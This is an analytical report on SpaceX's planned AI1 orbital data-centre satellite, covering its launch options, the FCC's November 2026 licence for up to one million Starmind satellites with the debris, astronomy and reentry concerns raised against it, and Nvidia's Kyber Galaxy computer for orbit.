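Falcon 9 could easily lift one AI1, since even three tons would be a small part of its capacity. The folded satellite would probably also fit in the rocket's nose cone, which holds more than 100 cubic meters. If the 600 square meters of solar panel folded into layers 1 cm thick, they would fill 6 cubic meters, and 110 square meters of radiator in 3 cm layers would add about 3. The later version, with 250 kW of panels, would need perhaps 15 cubic meters on the same assumptions.

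The orbit also favors Falcon 9. To reach a sun-synchronous orbit, a rocket must fly slightly west of due north or due south. From SpaceX's Starship site in Texas, on the Gulf coast next to the Mexican border, both routes cross land almost immediately. Starship would have to curve over the sea, which uses extra fuel, or launch from Florida, where SpaceX is still preparing its Starship pads. Falcon 9 already flies to sun-synchronous orbits from California and Florida, and SpaceX launched 78 rockets in the first half of 2026, nearly all of them Falcons.

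AI1 may be too wide to launch on Falcon 9. SpaceX designed Starlink V3 for Starship's wide cargo bay, and it is too big for a Falcon 9. AI1 will borrow technology from V3's solar panels, so it may fold to a similar width. If so, SpaceX would have to choose between waiting for Starship and designing a narrower version. It faced the same choice a few years ago, when Starship was not ready to launch the second generation of Starlink satellites. It built the smaller V2 Mini for Falcon 9 and has since launched thousands of them.

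SpaceX could meet the 2027 date without Starship if it designs AI1 to fit both Falcon 9 and Starship. But a Falcon 9 launch would not help show that SpaceX can reach orbit cheaply enough for the rest of the plan.

### SpaceX's record on dates

Musk is known for missing his target dates, often by years. Yet SpaceX has also done things on schedule that few outsiders thought possible.

| Goal | Target, and when SpaceX set it | What happened |
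|---|---|---|
| First Falcon 9 flight | 2007 (set in 2005) | June 2010 |
| First Falcon Heavy flight | 2013 (set in 2011) | February 2018 |
| First astronauts on Crew Dragon | 2017 (set in 2014) | May 2020 |
| First Starlink service | about 2020 (set in 2015) | public test service in October 2020 |
| Starship in orbit | within six months (set in September 2019) | September 2026 |
| Falcon launches in 2023 | 100 | 96, compared with 61 the year before |
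| Starship launches in 2025 | up to 25 (set in November 2024) | 5 |
| First Starlink V3 launches for service | first half of 2026 (set in 2025) | September 2026 |

The worst delays involved new rockets and crewed spacecraft. Starship reached orbit exactly seven years after Musk predicted that it would take less than six months. SpaceX kept to its schedules much better when it put new satellites on an existing rocket, as with Starlink, or flew a working rocket more often. AI1 would also be a new satellite on an existing rocket if it flew on a Falcon 9, but it would have to remove an average of 175 kW of heat from a single computer, which Starlink's first satellites did not.

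On the August call, Musk expected the next Starship flight at the end of August and thought SpaceX might catch the ship on it. SpaceX later aimed for September 22, then moved the flight to September 28 without giving a reason, according to *SpaceX pushes next Starship launch back to Sept. 28* (Wall, 2026). It did not try to catch the ship until the following flight, in November. Within four months of the call, the flight had slipped by about one month and the catch attempt by about two and a half. Musk also said that SpaceX would try to catch both stages in 2026, and it has caught the ship.

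His longer forecasts look much less likely. He told investors that Starship would probably fly at least once a day by August 2027. The shortest gap between flights in 2026 so far is 46 days, and it will fall to 33 if the December flight leaves on time. He also expected about 1,000 V3 satellites in orbit around the second quarter of 2027. With 52 already in orbit and 26 on each flight, SpaceX would need 37 more flights by the end of June, or more than one a week. Carrying more satellites per flight would reduce that number, but SpaceX has not yet done so.

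SpaceX could launch one AI1 in the last quarter of 2027, but the schedule has little slack. Starlink V3 missed its window by three months, although SpaceX had already built thousands of Starlinks. The same delay would move AI1 into 2028, the year given in the prospectus. The companies are also trying something new in both the computer and its cooling system, so a longer delay would not be surprising.

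"Significant scale in 2028" is harder to believe, partly because Musk has not said what it means. SpaceX launched two Starlink prototypes in February 2018 and began launching its first full production model 21 months later, in November 2019. If AI1 takes as long after a launch in late 2027, the first production satellites would launch in the second half of 2029. Starlink also grew more slowly than SpaceX had hoped. In a 2015 internal forecast later published by The Wall Street Journal, SpaceX projected more than 40 million subscribers by 2025. Constellation Research puts the number at 12 million in June 2026.

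If scale means one gigawatt, SpaceX would need 230 to 320 Starship flights in 2028 at 44 tons per flight, more than twice as many as at the planned 100 tons. SpaceX's new $100 billion spaceport in Louisiana could eventually handle many such flights, but Ehsan reported that its first launch would come in 2029 at the earliest. A few dozen AI1 satellites would be a more realistic goal for 2028. Twenty-six of them, one Starship load of the size flown so far, would supply 3 to 5 megawatts, less than a thousandth of the computing capacity Musk expects SpaceX to have on the ground by the end of 2027.

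## November 2026: the US licence for one million satellites

On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates radio and other communications, gave SpaceX permission to deploy up to one million Starmind satellites. One of the conditions bars SpaceX from the orbits where it planned to put nearly all of the satellites until the agency approves a debris plan for them.

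### What the FCC licenses

Satellites share a limited range of radio frequencies, and two transmitters on the same frequency can interfere with each other. A US company therefore needs an FCC license before its satellites transmit. The FCC also sets deployment deadlines so that nobody can hold on to frequencies that others want (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Since 2004, it has asked satellite operators how they will limit debris. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses the rocket separately.

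Starmind's satellites would normally communicate by laser, which the FCC does not license, so the agency's authority over the constellation depends on a backup radio link. If a satellite's lasers failed, operators would use the radio to check its condition, track it and send it commands.

### The January application

SpaceX applied on January 30, and the FCC summarized the request a few days later in *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). SpaceX asked to launch up to one million satellites to altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km, in layers ("shells") up to 50 km thick. Some orbits would be sun-synchronous and others tilted about 30° to the equator. Lasers would connect the satellites to one another and to Starlink.

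SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive several rules. It wanted the agency to consider its application without inviting rivals to apply for the same frequencies at the same time. It asked for an exemption from the deployment deadlines and from the bond that a company forfeits if it doesn't build what it promised. It also asked to leave some details of radio beams and orbits off the standard form.

SpaceX gave more detail on March 16 in its reply to objectors, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), which includes a "representative" arrangement of 998,240 satellites.

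| Altitude | Type of orbit | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| 686–718 km | tilted about 30° | 249,750 |
| 707–744 km | sun-synchronous | 244,882 |
| 946–978 km | tilted about 30° | 249,750 |
| 967–1,002 km | sun-synchronous | 253,858 |

Half of these satellites would not have the near-constant sunlight that is SpaceX's main reason for going to orbit. At these heights, a satellite at 30° inclination spends between a fifth and a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, so it would need a large battery or have to pause computing often.

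Each sun-synchronous shell would have a single ring of more than 11,000 satellites, about 4 km apart. Each satellite would reach the position of the one ahead in about half a second.

### What the FCC approved

Press accounts give different altitudes because some rely on SpaceX's application and others on the licence. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) reports that SpaceX asked for 500 to 2,000 km and that the FCC approved shells between 500 and 1,002 km. The licence covers six separate bands within the approved range.

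The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for the two bands below 600 km, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). SpaceX must submit a final debris plan and have its licence modified before it deploys satellites in the other four bands, which start at 686 km or higher. Those four appear to be the ones in the March table. If SpaceX still plans to distribute its satellites as that table shows, more than 99.8% of the million need this further approval, and about 1,760 could go into the lower bands.

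The FCC normally requires satellites in low Earth orbit to reenter the atmosphere within five years of finishing their work. SpaceX asked for the option of moving some of the higher ones into disposal orbits around the Earth or into orbit around the Sun, and the FCC deferred that request too. In January, it had also deferred a decision on 14,988 Starlink satellites meant for orbits above 600 km (SatNews, 2026). Under rules that the FCC adopted in July, a company whose debris plan is still pending can't integrate its satellites for launch, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). It is unclear whether those rules apply to SpaceX's application, which was filed in January, before the FCC adopted them.

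The radio limits should hinder SpaceX little. It requested 18.3–19.3 GHz for signals to the ground and received the upper half of that range. It also received the 28.6–29.1 GHz it requested for signals to the satellites. It may use both bands only for backup and emergencies. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX must also stop transmitting if it causes documented interference, and it can't demand protection from interference caused by others.

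SpaceX did not get its exemption from deadlines. Articles that mention 2033 and 2040 are describing the first and last of four.

| Deadline (November 25) | Satellites in operation | Average added per year since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | – |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |

The first deadline is very easy, since SpaceX has seven years to launch one satellite, while Amazon had six years to launch half of its 3,232 internet satellites. The later deadlines are extremely demanding. SpaceX has launched about 2,300 of its main Starlink model a year, and the table excludes the extra launches needed to replace satellites that wear out.

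Missing a later deadline might have little effect on SpaceX. GeekRadar describes the deadlines as conditions for keeping the license, but Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) notes that the FCC did not specify whether SpaceX must launch all one million. When a company falls short, the FCC has usually capped its constellation at the number of satellites already operating. In that case, SpaceX would lose permission only for satellites it wasn't yet operating.

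SpaceX must also report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed, how many have reentered, and how often it has had to act to avoid a close approach.

### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. SpaceX argued that the law excludes decisions whose effects lie entirely outside the United States, and that this exclusion covers everything a satellite does in orbit, including its reentry. It added that FCC rules exempt satellite licences from individual environmental review except in extraordinary circumstances, and that a federal appeals court had upheld this approach for Starlink in 2024.

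The second argument is much stronger than the first. A satellite that burns up leaves metal in the upper atmosphere, where the air circulates worldwide, including over the United States. It is also reasonable to ask whether a million satellites count as an extraordinary circumstance, since the Starlink case concerned thousands.

The FCC did not address the scientific question. Smith reports that the agency considered effects on the environment and astronomy to be outside its jurisdiction. The FAA reviews the effects of launches, but nobody is clearly responsible for studying what happens when the satellites come down.

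### Whether the license covers the 2027 satellite

The first AI1 will probably fly under this licence, although a search found no statement from SpaceX or the FCC confirming it. SpaceX told the FCC that Starmind would use several versions of the hardware, and AI1 is the first.

In June SpaceX gave an altitude range of 600 to 800 km for AI1, but it can't yet use any band above 600 km. It could fly the first satellite lower, which would fit its March statement that it would start low in case the design had a systemic fault. Boucher (2026), in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*, also expects the first satellites to fly low, just below some Canadian ones. To fly it above 600 km, SpaceX needs approval for its final debris plan before late 2027. It could also ask for a separate experimental licence, as it did for its first two Starlink prototypes.

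The launch also needs FAA approval, which should be routine for a Falcon 9. Starship would need a license that covers its route to a sun-synchronous orbit, and a waiver if the ship is to return to its launch site.

FCC staff issued the decision on the agency's behalf, so opponents have 30 days to ask the commissioners to review it, though a request doesn't suspend the licence by itself. If the first AI1 satellite reaches its assigned orbit and works, SpaceX will have met the 2033 deadline about six years early. The 15-year licence term will start when SpaceX certifies that the satellite is operating.

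### The objections from Amazon and Viasat

Amazon Leo (2026), Amazon's satellite internet business, petitioned the FCC on March 6 to deny the application. It competes with Starlink, so it had a commercial reason to object. According to Payload, Amazon complained that SpaceX gave a 1,500 km range of altitudes and no launch timeline. Gizmodo reports that Amazon also wanted details of the satellite's design, its radio signals and the plan for avoiding collisions. Amazon called the proposal "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan" and said it could take centuries to carry out.

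Amazon is right that the launches would take centuries at the 2025 rate of about 2,600 tons a year worldwide. A million AI1 satellites would weigh at least 1.7 million tons, which would take some 650 years to launch at that rate. But SpaceX is counting on Starship to raise the rate enormously.

FCC chairman Brendan Carr replied that Amazon should focus on its own deployment deadline, which it was about to miss by roughly 1,000 satellites, Via Satellite (2026) reported. This didn't answer the objection. SpaceX responded more directly, saying Amazon contradicted itself by calling the constellation both unlikely to be built and a threat to competition. But both claims can be true, because a license for satellites that never fly could still discourage rivals from planning to use the same orbits. SpaceX says it has never asked for exclusive use of an orbit. The FCC shared at least one of Amazon's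 concerns, since it wants a final debris plan before SpaceX uses the higher bands.

Amazon also warned of a "wall of satellites" that would get in the way of other companies' launches. SpaceX replied that its system would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km, which it calculated by adding up the volumes of imaginary tubes, each one kilometer wide, around every orbit. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is a poor measure of risk because a rocket heading to a higher orbit has to cross the bands where the satellites are concentrated. SpaceX's better argument is that it has launched more than 10,000 Starlinks without seriously restricting anyone's launch times, and that it publishes its satellites' positions so that others can plan around them.

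Viasat, which provides internet service from much higher orbits, objected, citing radio interference and congestion. SpaceX replied that Viasat wrongly assumed all one million satellites would transmit continuously, when they would use radio only for troubleshooting. The FCC made that limit a condition of the license, which mostly settles the matter unless a common fault disables many satellites' lasers at once. SpaceX also accused Viasat of operating satellites without authorization for seven years, which has no bearing on whether Starmind would cause interference.

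### Collisions and dead satellites

Viasat and Amazon submitted estimates of collision risk. SpaceX rejected them, saying they assumed unreasonable orbits and failure rates, but gave no probability of its own. It promised detailed calculations once the design was more mature.

The basic relationship is simple if objects move at random through a band of space:

collisions per year = ½ × N² × σ × v / V

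N is the number of objects, σ is the area within which two of them would hit each other, v is their relative speed in distance per year, and V is the volume of the band. Doubling the number of satellites quadruples the number of collisions, and doubling the area as well doubles it again. Working satellites don't move at random, because operators keep them in orderly rings and steer them away from anything they can track. The formula applies better to dead satellites and to fragments too small to track, generally those under about 10 cm.

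If one such fragment stayed in the band between 707 and 744 km and approached satellites at a relative speed of 10 km per second, it would hit a single AI1 about once in 200,000 years. This estimate uses AI1's June design, which has about 710 square meters of solar panel and radiator, and assumes that half of that area would face an object coming from a random direction. With the 244,882 satellites in SpaceX's table, the fragment would hit one of them about once a year.

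Many hits would only make a hole in a solar panel. A larger object could break a satellite into thousands of pieces, each of which could hit another satellite. The NASA scientist Donald Kessler described this chain reaction in 1978. The astrophysicist Adam Becker raised it again after the FCC's decision, in Grantham-Philips (2026), *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers*.

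The danger lasts longer at higher altitudes, where there is less air to slow debris down. NASA's rule of thumb is that debris falls within several years from orbits below 600 km, in centuries from 800 km, and in a thousand years or more from above 1,000 km. AI1 would fall faster than most satellites because it is light for its size. The table gives rough calculations for average solar activity, assuming that a dead AI1 weighs 1.9 tons and tumbles.

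| Starting altitude | Typical compact satellite | Dead AI1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km | about 3 years | about 2 months |
| 700 km | about 70 years | about 4 years |
| 1,000 km | more than 1,000 years | about 100 years |

These times could be several times longer when the Sun is quiet, because the upper atmosphere then shrinks. A dead AI1 would also stay up much longer if it settled with its panels edge-on to its direction of travel. If its thrusters failed, drag on AI1's large panels might still bring it down from 700 km within the FCC's five-year limit, but could not do so from 1,000 km.

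SpaceX told the FCC that it had only one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation. This good record is weaker evidence about the higher bands, because Starlinks fly at around 550 km or lower, where atmospheric drag brings dead satellites down fairly quickly. SpaceX's table lists about 500,000 satellites between 946 and 1,002 km. If one in a thousand of these failed each year and couldn't descend, that would add 500 dead satellites a year, and most would still be in orbit decades later.

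The first AI1 adds almost nothing to this risk, especially below 600 km. If it failed there, it would probably reenter within months, and other operators could easily track it until then because it is so large.

### Bright satellites and telescopes

The American Astronomical Society (AAS), which represents professional astronomers, had asked the FCC to reject the application and said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval. *Astronomers Warn SpaceX's Orbital Data Centers Could Threaten Night Sky* (Keith, 2026) reports that the AAS sees a fundamental threat to ground-based astronomy. The AAS argues that Starmind satellites would be brighter than existing ones because they are larger, and visible for more of the night because they are higher.

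Satellites in higher orbits do stay visible for longer each night. A satellite overhead at 550 km goes dark when the Sun is 23° below the horizon. At 1,000 km it stays lit until the Sun is 30° below, which adds roughly half an hour of visibility at each end of the night. The effect on brightness is less clear. AI1 has about two and a half times the panel area of a Starlink V3, but doubling a satellite's distance makes it look four times fainter. The angle and coating of the panels can matter more than their area or distance.

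SpaceX aims to keep the satellites fainter than magnitude 7, slightly too faint for most people to see without binoculars. Astronomers proposed this limit partly to protect the camera of the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which photographs the whole southern sky every few nights. An object five magnitudes lower than another is 100 times brighter. Rubin can detect objects of about magnitude 24 in one exposure, so a satellite at magnitude 7 is about six million times brighter than the faintest objects it can detect. The satellite leaves a streak that software can mask, but the data under the streak are lost. SpaceX's target is voluntary, and Starlink satellites have often been brighter than magnitude 7.

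If a million satellites were spread evenly around the Earth and all were in sunlight, they would leave about 20 streaks in a typical 30-second Rubin exposure of the sky overhead, since each satellite would appear in about one exposure in 50,000. The real distribution would be uneven. Satellites in dawn-dusk orbits would mostly affect observations around twilight. The others would be concentrated near 30° north and 30° south, the latitude of Rubin, because a satellite in a tilted orbit spends the most time near its northern and southern limits.

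The satellites would also affect telescopes in low orbit. A NASA team estimated in 2025 that a total of 560,000 satellites would leave streaks in about 40% of the Hubble Space Telescope's images, and in 96% of the images from three newer or planned telescopes.

Satellites can also interfere with infrared telescopes, because they glow with their own heat even when no sunlight reaches them. A radiator at 60 °C glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 9 micrometers, in a range that passes through the atmosphere and that astronomers observe from the ground. AI1's solar panels would emit more heat than its computer, probably over 500 kW. SpaceX acknowledges that there are no widely accepted limits for infrared light from satellites, and says it is working on them with the National Science Foundation.

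The AAS also worried about stray emissions in the frequencies that radio telescopes use. SpaceX answered that the backup radios would rarely be on and would have filters. That seems sufficient if the radios are used as rarely as the licence requires.

The FCC answered that it has no authority over visible and infrared light. The AAS replied that no other licensing agency can take these concerns into account, so protecting telescopes depends on SpaceX keeping its promises.

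### What is left when satellites burn up

Letting dead satellites burn up in the atmosphere keeps them from accumulating in orbit, but it turns much of their aluminum into fine particles of aluminum oxide. These can take decades to sink into the ozone layer, where they may help chlorine destroy ozone. Researchers at the University of Southern California estimated in 2024 that a 250 kg satellite produces about 30 kg of the particles. They expected the constellations planned at the time to release about 360 tons a year, several times the natural amount from meteors.

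A million AI1 satellites lasting five years each would mean 200,000 reentries a year, or about 550 a day. At 1.7 tons each, they would bring down 340,000 tons a year. If the proportion of aluminum were the same as in the California estimate, this would produce about 41,000 tons of aluminum oxide a year, more than 100 times what the researchers expected from the earlier constellations. AI1 may contain less aluminum, and some satellites may never reenter, but the total would have to be many times smaller to be reassuring. A single AI1 would produce about 200 kg of oxide, which is insignificant next to the amount from the Starlinks that already burn up every week.

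SpaceX cites two studies for the European Space Agency that found the effect of reentries negligible compared with other human activities. The FCC relied on them when it approved 7,500 Starlinks in 2022, but they can't establish whether the effect would be negligible for a constellation more than 100 times as large. SpaceX also says it will start with far fewer satellites than the licence allows, time some reentries so that scientists can measure them, and adjust its plans before expanding. This approach is sensible, but judging by press accounts of the order, the FCC has not made it a condition.

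Sending old satellites into orbit around the Sun would avoid both the particles and the debris, but it would take far more fuel. With thrusters as efficient as Starlink's, a satellite at 1,000 km would use less than 2% of its mass as propellant to descend far enough to reenter, compared with about a quarter to escape Earth's gravity. For AI1, a quarter is roughly half a ton, as much as its computer weighs.

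## December 2026: Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy system

On December 1, six days after the FCC's decision, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, the computer that AI1 is to carry, at its GTC developer conference in Washington, D.C. In August, Nvidia had described the machine only as a ground rack that the two companies were adapting for orbit. The December design keeps the rack's chips but puts them in a much smaller box with different internal wiring. Nvidia wants other satellite builders to use it too.

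### From a cabinet to a box

Nvidia lists 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the same as in the ground rack. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX’s 2027 Launch* (2026) gives 32 CPUs, which is almost certainly a mistake. The chips come in sets of two GPUs and one CPU (SiliconANGLE, March 2026), so 72 GPUs go with 36 CPUs. Also, 32 CPUs cannot be divided equally among the machine's 18 compute blades.

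GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) reports that Kyber Galaxy has 18 compute blades and nine switch blades, which are slim modules that slide into a chassis like the trays in the ground rack. The ground rack has the same number of each type of tray. The main difference is that the blades plug into a midplane, a rigid circuit board that carries the NVLink signals between the GPUs and the switches, while the ground rack's trays plug into a spine of thousands of copper cables at the back of the cabinet.

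The midplane should help the machine survive launch. A rocket shakes its cargo for several minutes, and a loose cable can sway, rub through its insulation or work its way out of a socket, but engineers can clamp a board along its edges. The lower weight also helps, because a Falcon 9 can subject its cargo to about six times the force of gravity. The fastenings of an 1,800 kg rack would have to hold the equivalent of almost 11 tons, compared with 3 tons for a half-ton box. A short box is also stiffer than a tall cabinet. A box a third as tall as the cabinet but otherwise identical would naturally sway about nine times as fast, making it less likely to resonate with the slow swaying of the rocket.

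The sockets remain a weak point because vibration rubs their tiny metal contacts against one another, and a worn contact can cut a GPU off from the rest. If the midplane cracks, nobody can replace it in orbit.

Assembly is simpler because workers or robots can slide in finished blades instead of connecting cables. They can also test each blade separately and replace a faulty one before launch. This matters little for a single satellite, but adding a gigawatt in 2028 would take about 5,700 computers, or 16 a day. With 27 blades in each computer, the factory would have to install more than 400 blades a day.

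Liquid carries heat away from the chips inside the box, much as it does on the ground. The ground rack's trays already have no fans, which helps because parts cooled by moving air would overheat in a vacuum. Every part that gets warm, including the voltage regulators and drives, needs a solid path to conduct its heat to the coolant. The plumbing is harder in the smaller box because the same flow of coolant has to fit into a third of the space.

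### The midplane and the schedule

The midplane may also be the biggest risk to the schedule. Nvidia has been developing a ground rack, Kyber, that also uses a midplane and is meant for a later chip, Rubin Ultra. In July, James (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* that the research firm SemiAnalysis blamed the delay on midplane problems. Very fast signals fade sooner in a circuit board than in a good copper cable, and a large board with many layers is hard to make without defects.

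Kyber Galaxy may need an easier version of the midplane. The ground Kyber rack that Nvidia showed in March had two chassis, each with 18 compute sleds of four GPU sockets. One chassis would therefore hold 72 GPUs, which suggests that Kyber Galaxy is roughly half of that rack with current Rubin chips. Nvidia hasn't said whether the two machines share a midplane. If they do, SpaceX is counting on a part in 2027 that may not be ready for Nvidia's ordinary customers until 2028. If the orbital midplane is smaller or simpler, the ground rack's delay may not affect Kyber Galaxy.

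### The weight target

Nvidia says the box is one third the size of the ground rack, which would be about half a cubic meter. It is less clear whether Nvidia has achieved the weight reduction. GeekRadar describes one third of the mass and volume as a target, while TechSpot reports that Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for data center computing, told reporters the machine weighs about half a metric ton. That is roughly consistent with a third of the ground rack's 1,800 kg, or 600 kg. Nvidia is comparing the box with the current Vera Rubin NVL72, although EconoTimes compares it with the larger Kyber rack.

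Nvidia also claims in its release that Kyber Galaxy "delivers the same compute density of its terrestrial counterpart in one-third the size". Taken literally, the same density in a third of the volume would mean a third of the computing power. Nvidia presumably means the same computing power, which would make the density three times as high.

The reduction is necessary because the ground rack weighs more than 1.7 tons, SpaceX's lower estimate for the entire AI1 satellite. At half a ton, the computer would make up 24–29% of the satellite's mass. Buck compared it to the payload of a typical commercial satellite, which is fair for weight, but few commercial payloads use close to 120 kW.

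Nvidia hasn't published a list of what it removed. A satellite doesn't need the steel cabinet or the power supplies that convert alternating current from the grid. It also needs far fewer network cards, since AI1's planned laser links carry about a terabit per second, less than 2% of what the ground rack's cards can carry. Removing most of the cards would save power as well as weight.

### Who supplies what

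Nvidia supplies the computer and leaves the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications and launch to its partners. For Starmind, SpaceX is responsible for all five. Tangermann (2026), in *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space*, credits Nvidia with the radiators. Under this division of work, SpaceX is responsible for them, although the two companies are designing the system together.

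SpaceX wants hotter coolant because it allows a smaller radiator, but hotter coolant slows Nvidia's chips. Neither company has published the temperature they agreed on, or how much power SpaceX has promised to deliver to the computer, so outsiders can only estimate how fast it will run.

SpaceX's work could also help its competitors. Nvidia says the collaboration will produce a "reference architecture", a basic design that other companies can follow to build their own systems. SpaceX may accept this because it can sell those companies launches and higher production could make the computers cheaper. SpaceX and Nvidia haven't published their terms, so SpaceX could also have secured the first machines for itself.

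Kyber Galaxy will also come in a smaller version, with performance comparable to Nvidia's four-GPU NVL4. Four Rubin chips draw up to about 7 kW, so this version might suit a satellite like the 8 kW Starcloud-2 if the rest of the machine used very little power. The smaller version may be the Space-1 module, announced in March, under a new name. StorageReview described a slide from the March announcement showing a module with four GPUs, and Nvidia's current product page for space lists Kyber Galaxy but not Space-1.

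### Whether AI1 can run it at full speed

Nvidia (2026) puts each satellite's peak speed at 3.6 exaflops (3,600 petaflops) in the four-bit NVFP4 format. That is exactly 72 times the 50-petaflop peak of one Rubin GPU and equal to the ground rack's peak. This suggests that Nvidia multiplied the chip's specification by 72, since a measurement of a machine with different wiring and cooling would be unlikely to match exactly. GeekRadar points out that the design notes give no figure for sustained performance in orbit.

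Nvidia has published no power rating for either machine. At their limit, the GPUs alone would draw 130 kW. If the CPUs, switches and other parts add 25 kW, the total would be about 155 kW, near the middle of the 120–180 kW range estimated for the ground rack. This total would exceed both the 120 kW average and the 150 kW peak in SpaceX's June design.

The table compares the average power of each version of AI1 with this estimate and with the top of the range.

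| Version of AI1 | Average power | Share of 155 kW | Share of 180 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, also on SpaceX's page | 120 kW | 77% | 67% |
| Reported in July | 160 kW | 103% | 89% |
| Reported in August | 175 kW | 113% | 97% |
| Reported in October | 160–210 kW | 103–135% | 89–117% |

The June satellite could still carry the computer if the chips ran more slowly. A chip's power use rises in proportion to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage, and a slower chip can usually run at a lower voltage. Reducing the power from 155 to 120 kW would slow the chips by 8% if the voltage could fall in step with the clock, leaving a peak of 3.3 exaflops, or by 23% if the voltage had to stay the same, leaving 2.8 exaflops. The 8% estimate is optimistic because memory and switches don't save as much power when the GPUs slow down.

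The computer could also run at full speed part of the time. With an average supply of 120 kW, it could run at 155 kW for at most 77% of the time, so it would do no more work overall than the slower chips would. Running at full speed makes more sense for short bursts. If the radiator could shed only 120 kW, 100 kg of water in the cooling loop could absorb the extra 35 kW for about two minutes while warming by 10 °C.

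The remaining option, a larger satellite, is the only one SpaceX has publicly chosen. The 210 kW array in SpaceX's published design should be enough, even without the 250 kW that Musk promised in October. After five years of aging and a 10% loss on the way to the chips, the array would still deliver about 170 kW. Neither SpaceX nor Nvidia has said whether it will slow the chips or run them part-time.

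Cooling is less certain. Shedding 155 kW would take about 170 square meters of radiator with coolant at 45 °C, or almost 140 at 60 °C. The last published area, from SpaceX's June design, was 110 square meters. SpaceX therefore needs a larger radiator or a way to run the coolant hotter without slowing the chips.

In practice, the computer may often draw less than 155 kW, because GPUs generating text with a language model spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory, which leaves their arithmetic circuits partly idle. It would be useful to run a well-known model on Kyber Galaxy for a day and publish the number of tokens and the energy used, along with the same figures for a rack on the ground.

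### What "space-qualified" would require

Nvidia calls Kyber Galaxy "space-qualified" and says it tolerates radiation, recovers from bit flips and uses materials that release little gas. The builder and the customer of a space computer agree on the conditions it must survive, usually with a margin beyond what they expect in flight, because no single certificate makes a computer space-qualified. Engineers then test one unit to those limits and test each later unit more gently to avoid wearing it out.

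Plastics and glues give off vapor in a vacuum, and the vapor can condense on other surfaces. It can cloud the lenses of the laser links or darken a radiator's white coating, which then absorbs more sunlight. In the usual test, engineers heat a sample in a vacuum to 125 °C for 24 hours. The material passes if the sample loses less than 1% of its mass and less than 0.1% condenses on a cool plate nearby. If Kyber Galaxy contained 50 kg of materials that barely passed, the same treatment would leave up to 50 g of residue. A satellite runs cooler than 125 °C, but it runs for years, so builders often bake parts before launch to drive off the vapor.

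"Radiation-tolerant" is a weaker claim than "radiation-hardened". A tolerant machine can use commercial chips and suffer errors, as long as it survives them and recovers. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know:

- the total dose at which parts start to fail
- how often errors interrupt the machine in its planned orbit
- whether heavy nuclei can trigger latch-up, the runaway current that can burn out a chip

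The switches need testing as carefully as the GPUs, since a fault in one switch could slow or stop a job that uses all 72 GPUs. The midplane is less of a concern if it contains only copper tracks and sockets, which radiation at these doses would hardly affect.

A search found no published results from Nvidia or SpaceX for any of these tests on Kyber Galaxy. The companies may have run many of the tests privately, as Starcloud did with its chips. But Nvidia describes the project partly in the future tense, saying the collaboration "will establish" the reference design for space-qualified systems. "Space-qualified" is therefore best read as a design goal until the companies publish test results.

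### Intended uses

Nvidia has two uses in mind for Kyber Galaxy. The first is to take over some inference from data centers on Earth. Nvidia says the world's token use has grown more than 35-fold this year, partly because AI agents use so many. That growth explains the need for more computing capacity but doesn't explain putting it in orbit. One satellite with 72 GPUs adds very little capacity, so this use depends on deploying the constellation.

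The second use is processing data close to the satellites that collect it. On the same day, Nvidia announced GeoNeMo, a free toolkit for building AI agents that analyze maps, satellite photographs and radar data. In *NVIDIA GeoNeMo Helps Developers Build Agents to Speed Geospatial Intelligence*, Casterline (2026) gives wildfire detection and disaster response as examples and says that turning observations into something useful can currently take hours or days. TechSpot considers satellite data processing the more concrete of the two uses.

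The companies that Nvidia named have not yet shown demand for a 72-GPU machine in orbit. Amazon's cloud business is exploring how to offer GeoNeMo, and the mapping company Esri is developing systems with Nvidia. Planet Labs, which photographs the Earth, is adopting GeoNeMo to make its images searchable. Its satellites use the small Jetson Orin computer, and it plans to move to a newer Jetson. That choice fits the finding that today's imaging satellites need only a tiny fraction of an NVL72's power. SpaceX is the only customer Nvidia has named for Kyber Galaxy, although Wall (2026) notes in *The heart of Starmind* that other AI spacecraft could use it.

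Customers for either use would benefit from Kyber Galaxy's support for CUDA, the programming platform that most AI developers already use for Nvidia's GPUs. Developers can write and test a program on the ground and then run it in orbit with few changes. This is an advantage over processors built specially for space, though satellite software also has to cope with restarts and lost connections.

### Launch date and availability

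Nvidia is aiming for a launch in 2027. This is consistent with the fourth-quarter date Musk gave in August, which Techzine's *SpaceXAI sends Nvidia’s Vera Rubin into space* also reported, but it doesn't commit Nvidia to a particular quarter. In its release, Nvidia again offers features on a "when-and-if-available" basis.

Nvidia has to finish the computer well before the launch. If SpaceX needs three to six months to install it in the satellite and test them together, the computer would have to arrive between April and September 2027, four to ten months after the announcement. To meet the earlier end of that range, Nvidia would need a working prototype now or very soon. The lack of published test results doesn't mean the machine is behind schedule.

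Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit* that the satellites would travel on Starship. In the release, Musk says only that full reuse of Starship will make it possible to launch them in very large numbers. The release doesn't name a rocket for the first satellite.

### Reactions

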